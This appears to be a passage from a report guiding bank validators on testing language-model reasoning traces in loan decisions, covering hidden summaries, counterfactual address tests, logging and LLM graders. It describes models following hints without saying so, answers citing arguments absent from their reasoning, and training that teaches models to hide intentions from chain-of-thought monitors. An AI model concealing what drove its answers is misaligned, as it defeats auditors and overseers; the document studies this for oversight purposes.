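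The summariser can also change while the main model stays the same. AWS's *Extended thinking*, written for customers who buy Claude through Amazon, warned that the summariser's prompt could change. If summaries stopped mentioning overdrafts, a validator couldn't tell from the summaries alone whether the model had stopped considering overdrafts or the summariser had stopped reporting them.

Some requests for a reasoning summary return none. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply that appears to come from staff called this "known and expected" for the older o3 model in some cases, particularly when the request included tools. A loan assistant that retrieves its own documents uses tools, so a bank should check for missing summaries before it promises an auditor a trace for every file.

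A large bank may be able to negotiate better access. In a 2025 version of its guide *Extended thinking*, Anthropic told customers to contact its sales team in the rare cases where they needed the full output of Claude 4 models. AWS referred its customers to their account teams. Any agreement should specify which models it covers, since a right to read one model's reasoning is of little use after the provider replaces that model.

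### Running an open-weight model

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read the whole trace and keep it. It can also run intervention tests, which require editing the trace and letting the model continue. Commercial customers can't run these tests on current Claude models because Anthropic rejects requests that supply the beginning of the model's answer and doesn't let customers edit the reasoning they send back.

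The bank also decides when the model changes and can keep the same parameters for as long as it needs them, which no customer of a commercial model can count on. But it has to pay for the hardware, secure the system and employ people who can run it. The best open-weight model may also read loan files less accurately than the best commercial one.

A bank that uses a commercial model for loans can't rely on tests of an open-weight model, because traces differ too much between models for the results to carry over. Full access to a model lets the bank find out how faithful its traces are, but doesn't make them faithful.

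### When the answer omits what the reasoning mentions

Some banks will keep only the answer, either because the provider returns nothing else or because the answer seems to be the part that matters. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much they might lose. The study used nearly the same data as his *Lie to Me*, with 12 open-weight models answering exam questions that came with misleading hints. This time he searched the reasoning and the displayed answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". In 10,506 cases the model had followed the hint to a wrong answer:

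| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| In both | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| In the answer only | 48 | 0.5% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found a sign of the hint in about 33% of the cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. If the address had influenced 200 referrals and the same rates held, a reviewer would find a sign of it in about 66 of the stored answers and about 176 of the full records.

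Models varied widely in how often the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer omitted it, with 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a word connected with the hint, although 93% of its reasoning traces did.

Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. The models were answering multiple-choice questions, and those with the largest gaps usually answered with just a letter and no explanation. The reasoning also typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, so a common word such as "source" or "pattern" was much more likely to appear there by accident. A bank that asks the model for written reasons would probably see a smaller gap.

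Written grounds have a different weakness in that they can include arguments missing from the reasoning. Young found this when he read more than 60 cases closely. In one, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose a fact about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. Its reasoning included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported option B, but it then followed the hint to option D. Its answer defended D with an argument that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. It argued that these patients pass more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter.

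A loan assistant could do the same thing. Its hidden reasoning might be mostly about the owner's poorly written letter, while its answer gives five lines about cash flow. A bank that stores only the answer would then have a persuasive record of reasons that were absent from the reasoning before the answer. The bank should therefore also keep the reasoning wherever it can get it, and compare the two on a sample of files.

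Young tested no commercial models whose reasoning is hidden, so the study doesn't show how much a provider's summary would recover.

### Why the same file gives different results

A validator who runs the bakery's file twice may get two different traces and occasionally two different recommendations. The main cause is sampling. The model gives every possible next token a score, $z_i$, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

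$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose the model has an 85% chance of writing "refer" and a 15% chance of writing "approve" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the chances become 97% and 3%, and near 0 the model almost always writes "refer".

Traces vary more than recommendations because they contain many more tokens, each of which can differ between runs. If a second run has a 99.9% chance of picking the same token at each step, the chance that it reproduces a 2,000-token trace exactly is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. After the first difference, the model is continuing a different text and may raise different points about the bakery.

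Banks can no longer set the temperature to zero to make traces from current Claude models more reproducible, because these models reject any temperature other than the default. From the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic rejects every request that specifies a temperature, even the default. Claude also adjusts how much it reasons to the complexity of the request and may skip reasoning on a simple one, leaving no trace to keep.

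Setting the temperature to zero never guaranteed identical results, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the total. A machine that keeps four digits and adds 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 1,000, since it rounds 1,000.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. Different chips add in different orders, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests the provider is processing at the same moment. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks.

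Providers can also change the system without the customer noticing. A model's name may point to a newer version this month than last month. Where a provider offers fixed versions, the bank should request one by its full name, but the provider can still change the software that runs the model, the safety filters or the summariser. The provider will also eventually retire the version, after which the bank can no longer run it.

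An auditor should therefore not expect to reproduce a decision by running the file once. If the model originally approved the bakery's file 15% of the time, a single "approve" a year later proves little. Twelve approvals in 20 runs would be strong evidence of a change, because at the old rate about three would be expected. But she can make this comparison only if someone measured and recorded the 15% rate when the original decision was made.

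### Explaining a decision and reconstructing it

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, asked for comments on banks' use of AI. The *Response to Consultation* from AEPROSER, a Spanish trade association for outsourcing companies, usefully distinguishes explainability from "reconstructibility". Explainability concerns how the model behaves and the logic of its decisions. Reconstructibility concerns whether the institution can recover the chain that links the data, the model, the decision, the human oversight and the people accountable. The term "reconstructibility" is AEPROSER's proposal, not FSB policy.

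A bank can reconstruct a decision that it can't explain. Suppose the loan officer declines the bakery after the model refers it, and the owner complains two years later. The bank may never establish why the model recommended a referral, but it can still show what the model received and wrote, what the officer read, and on what grounds she declined. To do so, it needs to have kept seven things:

| Record | What to keep | Why it matters for the bakery |
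|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, including standing instructions | It shows which minimum ratio the model was applying |
| Retrieved documents | The exact text the model received | It shows whether the note about the oven lease reached the model |
| Model version | The provider, full version name, date and hosting service | It identifies what to test, if that version still exists |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, length limits, tools and any sampling settings | They may explain a short or missing trace |
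| Trace | Whatever came back, labelled raw, summary or empty, with the token count | It stops anyone mistaking a summary for the original |
| Output | The complete answer, before other software shortens it | It shows the recommendation and the stated grounds |
| Human action | Who decided, what she saw, what she changed and why | It shows whether she opened the accounts or read only the five lines |

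Banks are most likely to make mistakes when logging the documents the model was given. If the model was given a bakery's accounts, the log needs a copy of them rather than a link, because the owner may later send corrected accounts and the link would then open those. The log also needs the exact text the model received, since the software may have cut off the last pages or misread a scanned table.

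The trace is less essential than the rest of this record. With everything but the trace, a bank can at least show what the model had in front of it and, while the version is still available, run the file again, neither of which it can do with only the trace and the answer. The token count is worth keeping even when the trace is missing, because it shows how much of the reasoning the bank never saw, as when a provider bills for 6,000 tokens of reasoning and returns a 90-word summary.

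Some banks will tell the provider not to store their customers' data. OpenAI offers this option, and a bank that uses it should assume that its own log is the only copy. The log will be better evidence if software writes it automatically and nobody can edit it, because an auditor can then test the controls over the log instead of relying on the staff who operate the model. The log will also contain much confidential information about the bakery, so the bank has to restrict who can read it.

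### Training that changes how candid a model is

Even with a complete log, a bank can't tell how the provider trained the model, and training can make traces less revealing. Davies and Bearman warn that if a developer penalises particular content in the reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. For example, if a developer penalised every trace that mentioned a shortcut, the model might take just as many shortcuts but stop mentioning them.

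A bank that relied on traces would probably welcome such a model. Suppose the loan assistant sometimes skips the notes to the accounts, and an automated monitor finds 100 traces a month that mention this. After the vendor does this kind of training, the monitor might find 40. The validator would report an improvement, although the model might be skipping the notes as often as before.

A bank could not discover on its own what caused a model's reasoning to be obscured, because the evidence is in the vendor's training records. Davies and Bearman rated 21 possible disclosures about traces. They gave the disclosure of training pressure on written reasoning the lowest score for how easily an outsider could verify it, although they regard such pressure as the best-documented cause of obscured reasoning.

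Developers sometimes disclose that a new model's reasoning has become less useful for monitoring. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has said Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its past models, though the reasoning is still legible and informative. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that it showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. A bank that moved to it from GPT-5.6 could still have requested summaries, but loan officers could not have told from their format that the underlying reasoning had become less informative.

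### What developers report about their traces

Some of this information is public, and a validator should look for it before approving a new version. Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 on five subjects:

- whether qualified outsiders can see raw traces and relevant details of the model's architecture
- whether people can read the traces
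- whether the traces are faithful
- how often monitoring systems miss harmful behaviour
- how much a monitor gains from having the trace

All three developers received "full" on the last subject and "partial" on the other four. For faithfulness, Davies and Bearman wanted a set of tests that covers several kinds of failure and includes hint tests, tests that disturb the trace, and tests that reword it to check for hidden content. No developer reports such a set. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind has published separate research on faithfulness but does not report results systematically in its safety reports.

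These results come mostly from the developers' own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat, so a bank can't use them to rank vendors. It can more reasonably compare successive versions from one vendor, as long as the vendor has kept the same test. The disclosures are meant to show whether a monitor can catch a dangerous model, which differs from a bank's purpose, so a vendor could score well on all five subjects without anyone having checked whether its traces mention an applicant's address.

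US guidance treats understanding a vendor's model as sound practice, and a bank could use its contract to ask for what the public reports leave out. This could include notice before the vendor changes the model or the summariser, and faithfulness results for each version, measured by the same method. The bank could also ask the vendor to state whether any part of training graded the written reasoning, but it would have to take that statement on trust.

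Raw traces are harder to get. Davies and Bearman recommend opening them to governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators, but banks are not on their list. Some developers have shared raw traces under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Several banks could jointly pay an evaluator with such access to run a set of invented loan files through the model, with the address changed in half of them. The evaluator could then report how often the address appeared in the raw traces and how often it appeared in the summaries.

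## Testing a trace during validation, with a worked example

A bank that can read its model's traces can measure how often they mention a particular influence on the model's answers, such as the address on a loan file. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a method for this called the counterfactual test, in which a tester edits the input until the model's answer changes, then checks whether the explanation mentions the edit. Unlike a planted hint, the edit can be the kind of ordinary fact loan files already contain. The example below applies the test to the bakery's lender, using invented loan figures.

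### Four hundred loan files

The validator takes 400 old files, runs each one through the model, and stores the recommendation and the trace. She then changes each firm's address to one in another part of town, leaves everything else the same, and runs the files again in fresh sessions so that the model has no record of the earlier runs. When a recommendation changes, she reads both traces and records whether either gives the address or the area as a factor.

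Suppose 60 recommendations change, and a trace names the address in 24 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Sixty is a small sample, so she also needs a range. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96, which gives

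$$\frac{0.432 \pm 0.128}{1.064} \approx 0.29 \text{ to } 0.53$$

Even at the top of this range, nearly half of the changed recommendations came with no mention of the address.

The same results can also produce a much higher score. The recommendation changed without the trace mentioning the address in only 36 of the 400 pairs, so a vendor could truthfully report that 91% of pairs passed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which adapts the test to models that read images, gives both kinds of score for this reason. A pair whose recommendation stays the same can't fail, so the 91% mostly reflects how rarely the address changed the recommendation. A validator who finds a high score in a vendor's documentation should ask which pairs the denominator includes.

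She should also count mentions in the 340 pairs where nothing changed:

| | Trace names the address | Trace does not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changed | 24 | 36 |
| Recommendation stayed the same | 34 | 306 |

Here the traces name the address in 40% of the changed pairs and 10% of the others, so a mention is a useful warning. If they had named it in 136 of the 340 unchanged pairs, the rate would be 40% in both rows, and a mention would tell her nothing. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) criticises the simple counterfactual test for ignoring this comparison and proposes a correlation between the size of an edit's effect and whether the explanation mentions it. With yes-or-no data, and $a$ to $d$ standing for the four cells read from left to right, the correlation is

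$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The table gives 0.30, and the version with 136 mentions gives 0.

The image study found that explanations written after the answer followed the effect of an edit more closely than reasoning written before the answer. The result may not carry over, because those models had their built-in reasoning switched off and the questions were not about credit. It is still a good reason to run the test on both the trace and the explanation in the model's answer.

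Edits can go wrong too. When the researchers checked 141 of their image pairs by hand, the edit and its description were correct in 124. In a loan file, an edit could miss the old address on the letterhead of a bank statement. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* warns that an edit may also shift the model's focus to something else in the input. If the new address is in an expensive area, for example, the model might start to consider rent. The validator should decide before reading any traces whether "high rent" counts as naming the address.

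### How many of the changes are noise

The model sometimes gives a different recommendation for an identical file, so the validator reruns the 400 unchanged files as a control. If 20 recommendations change, about 20 of the original 60 changes may be noise, leaving only about 40 caused by the address.

She can't tell which 40 changes are real. If all 24 mentions belong to the real changes, the disclosure rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. If only four do, it is 10%. A reasonable middle course is to assume that traces name the address in 10% of the chance changes, as they did in the pairs where nothing changed. That accounts for two of the 24 mentions and leaves 22 out of 40, or 55%. But the number of chance changes, estimated at 20, is between about 13 and 30 by the Wilson formula, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 48% to 70%, before allowing for the small number of mentions.

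The control should go through the same preparation as the test. In the image study, the researchers also ran pictures through their editing software without removing anything, to measure how much the editing itself changed the answers. The bank's equivalent would be to use the same software to swap each address for another on the same street.

Repeated runs are a better remedy. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat each response as one draw from a distribution. They run a prompt many times, change something in it, run it many times again, and compare the two sets of responses. One of their measures is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

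$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Suppose the bakery's file produces 17 referrals and 3 approvals in 20 runs at its real address, and 11 referrals, 3 approvals and 6 refusals in 20 runs at the new address. The distance is half of 0.30 + 0 + 0.30, or 0.30. This gives the validator evidence about this particular file that a single pair of runs could not.

She still has to allow for chance. In one of their experiments, Garcia-Lorite and Merino ran each prompt 50 times and, for descriptive purposes, ignored differences of up to six percentage points. That margin is narrow, because if a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, two sets of 50 runs of the same prompt will differ by more than six points about a quarter of the time.

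Running all 400 files twenty times with each address would take 16,000 runs. Repeating only the 60 files whose result changed would take 2,400, but the bank would miss files where the address matters but the first two runs happened to agree.

### What a strong claim would cost

Suppose a developer wants the validation report to state that traces omit an influential address less than 1% of the time. If the true omission rate were 1%, the chance of finding no omissions in $n$ influenced cases would be $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, the validator needs this to be no more than 5%:

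$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So she needs 299 changed recommendations with no omissions. If 15% of recommendations change, as in the example, that takes roughly 2,000 pairs of files. If she finds one omission, she needs 473 changed recommendations, or about 3,150 pairs.

Noise makes this harder. With a 5% noise rate, about 100 of the 2,000 pairs would show a change by chance. An accurate trace would not cite the address as a factor in those cases, but the test would count each one as an omission, so even an ideal model would fail. The validator would first have to use repeated runs to establish that the address affected each of the 299 files.

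All this work would support a claim only about addresses. She would have to start again to test the owner's grammar or the number of overdrafts. She could partly avoid this by making edits without first deciding what might matter. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes tests that insert a word into a short text. In one example, adding "exultantly" changed the model's answer, and the explanation mentioned the word. In another, adding "grayish" had a large effect, but the explanation gave no sign of it. A validator could insert harmless words into owners' letters in the same way, and might discover sensitivities that no credit expert would have thought to test.

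Few banks will need a 1% claim. A disclosure rate near 40% is tolerable if validators use traces only to choose which files to examine. But if loan officers are reassured when a trace doesn't mention the address, the bank should tell them the rate is too low for that.

### A second language model as grader

People can read the 120 traces from the 60 changed pairs in a few days. For thousands of traces a month, a bank will want a second language model to check whether each one mentions the address. That model's mistakes can badly distort the measured disclosure rate.

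Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how. A grader has two accuracy rates. Applied to this test, $q_1$ is the share of traces naming the address that it recognises, and $q_0$ is the share of silent traces that it correctly marks as silent. If $\hat p$ is the share it marks as naming the address, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

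Suppose an automated grader, rather than a person, had produced the count of 24 in 60, with $q_1$ at 90% and $q_0$ at 70%. The corrected rate would be 0.10 / 0.60, or 17%, which means only ten of the 60 traces named the address. The grader found nine of them and wrongly counted 15 of the other 50.

To learn the two rates, people have to label a sample of traces. If they labelled 100 that name the address and 100 that don't, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% interval from 0% to about 40% for the corrected rate. The interval is wide partly because the test has only 60 cases and partly because the grader is inaccurate. With these accuracy rates, the grader also overstates every disclosure rate below 75%, so a model whose traces usually omit the address looks more transparent than it is.

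Real graders seem prone to this mistake. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested language models as judges of reasoning and found that they systematically overestimate how complete an incomplete trace is. The models were also much worse at locating an error than at detecting that one exists. A bank should therefore ask its grader a narrow question, such as whether the trace gives the firm's location as a factor, and require it to quote the sentence that does. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the trace. People would still need to read a sample of the traces in which the grader found no such sentence.

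A single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge a grader. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reports that its automatic grader, which detects whether a trace mentions the edit, was right in 130 of 141 hand-checked cases, or 92%. If traces rarely mention the edit, a grader could reach 92% by answering "no" nearly every time.

The bank also has to repeat the labelling when it changes models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that a grader makes the same errors on different models. If a new version writes in a more roundabout style, the grader could miss more disclosures, and the measured disclosure rate would fall even if the model disclosed just as often.

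Using several graders helps, but less than it appears to. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, warn of an "agreement illusion", where graders with the same blind spots agree on a wrong answer. They also note that graders tend to reward persuasive reasoning even when it is wrong, and suggest hiding the reasoning from the grader where appropriate. A bank can't do that here, because it wants the reasoning graded.

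Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 grade 10,276 traces, about half a cent each, so money is not the main obstacle. The rates from his two main methods were 13 percentage points apart, even though his 95% intervals were less than two points wide. Those Wilson intervals account for sampling error but not for disagreement over what counts as disclosure. Young recommends using at least two graders and reporting the range of their results. He had no human labels, so his study can't show which method was closer to a careful reader's judgement.

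### What the published frameworks leave out

Payzun and colleagues at the consultancy Prometeia propose a full validation scheme for language models in finance. It covers data, model design, performance, governance and IT, and ends in approval, conditional approval or rejection. Their position paper draws on their industry experience and reports no experiment.

They give traces a prominent place, but by "trace" they mainly mean a log of an agent's tool calls, like the agentic tracing that Hsu recommends, rather than written reasoning. Validators check this log for wrong tools, missing permissions and endless loops. They mention reasoning among the things a validator can inspect, but propose no test of whether it reports what drove the answer. A bank that adopted their scheme and filed the bakery's five lines under "trace evidence" would be using the term more broadly than they usually do.

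The term "faithfulness" can cause a similar misunderstanding. Bhattacharyya and colleagues define it as the number of statements in an output that the retrieved documents support. The bakery's trace could be perfectly faithful in this sense, with every figure matching the accounts, and still omit the address. A vendor's faithfulness score may measure either property, so the validator has to ask the vendor which one it measures.

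The Wells Fargo team covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but does not discuss reasoning traces. They consider a generative model's overall behaviour much harder to explain than a single output, and suggest that profiling its behaviour on chosen sets of test cases might help. Garcia-Lorite and Merino work only with the responses a model returns, so their method suits a bank whose vendor hides the reasoning. Together the three papers supply most of the other tests a bank needs, but no test of the trace itself.

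### Design, outcomes and monitoring

Traces help most with assessing conceptual soundness by providing a rule the validator can test. Suppose the rule in most of them is to approve firms with a ratio of at least 1.25, decline those below 1.00 and refer the rest. She can put those conditions in a spreadsheet and apply them to the 400 files. If the spreadsheet matches the model's answers on 380, it reproduces them as well as the model itself did in the control, where 20 answers changed. The developers would then have to explain why the bank needs a language model for anything beyond extracting the figures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend such comparisons with simpler methods to justify the extra complexity.

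If the stated rule matched on only 300 of the 400 files, she would look for other influences in the quarter where it failed. Even a match on 380 would not rule out an effect of the address, because firms in prosperous areas may also have better ratios. Only the test with changed addresses can separate the effect of the address from that of the ratios. The rule also doesn't show that the prompt is sound. To test the prompt, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest small changes that should make no difference, such as synonyms, misspellings or a different order of documents.

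In outcomes analysis, traces can suggest why loans failed, as long as the bank also reads the traces for loans that didn't. Say 35 of 700 loans default, and the model praised the owner's long record in 21 of them. If it gave the same praise in 399 of the 665 loans that didn't default, the share is 60% in both groups, so the praise doesn't help explain the defaults. If the traces missed an equipment lease in 12 of the 35 but only 20 of the 665, the validator would have a much better lead and could check it against the accounts. Whoever reads the traces shouldn't know which loans defaulted, because hindsight makes almost any sentence look like a warning. The repayment records remain the evidence of how well the model performs, and Payzun and colleagues want banks to report them by category, with the worst failures, because an average can hide both.

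For ongoing monitoring, the bank can keep the 400 pairs and run them again whenever the vendor, the prompt or the retrieval software changes. Payzun and colleagues would treat these as controlled changes that call for new testing. With about 60 changed recommendations each time, the test will detect only large shifts in disclosure. A fall from 24 mentions to 15 could easily be chance, while a fall to 12 probably isn't. Garcia-Lorite and Merino allow each new set of responses to be compared with either the previous set or the original one. The bank should do both, since monthly comparisons with the previous set would miss a drift of two points a month.

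Between tests, counting what the traces mention is an easy way to spot possible changes. If 30% of them cited overdrafts in March and only 5% do in April, someone should rerun old files to find out why.

### Challenge and audit

An American Banker commentary predicts that examiners will still ask about generative AI, "What is your effective challenge?" A bank can't answer by producing traces, but a critic can use them because they contain claims specific enough to be proved wrong. Developers could also bias the test in their system's favor by picking a factor that the model usually discloses, counting any passing mention of the town, or choosing files with so few borderline cases that almost nothing changes. The validator should therefore choose the factor, the files, the definition of a mention and the pass mark before the first run. She should also avoid a grader from the same vendor as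 the model, since Payzun and colleagues list a preference for outputs from the same family among the known biases of such graders.

Her most important finding may be that the address changes about 40 of the 400 recommendations in the example. The bank has to deal with that whether or not the traces mention the address. It could remove addresses from the files before giving them to the model, then check whether the neighbourhood still affects the recommendations through the owner's letter. For her work to count as effective challenge, she needs the authority to get this done.

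An auditor reviewing the bakery's loan needs to know whether the address affected that one file, which the disclosure rate across 400 files can't show. If the bank can still run the same version of the model, she can test this by rerunning the file 20 times at each address. She can also check the facts that the trace cites, perhaps with a method that Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe for finding invented content. A language model lists the key facts in an output, writes a question about each, and answers the questions separately. The auditor then compares the answers with the original. For the bakery, a question about how much the firm must pay each year could expose the missed oven lease. The checking model could overlook the lease too, so she should look up the most important figures herself.

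Sometimes the text reveals a mistake without further testing. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to classify a borrower with an income of €60,000 and debt payments of €24,000, a ratio of 40%, which their rules put in the medium category. When they asked for the classification first and the explanation second, the model began some responses with "High risk", worked out the ratio, and changed the classification to medium a few lines later. It reached the right classification by the end of every response. A bank whose software saved only the first line would have recorded some such borrowers as high risk, and an auditor could discover the error only if the bank had also kept the explanation.
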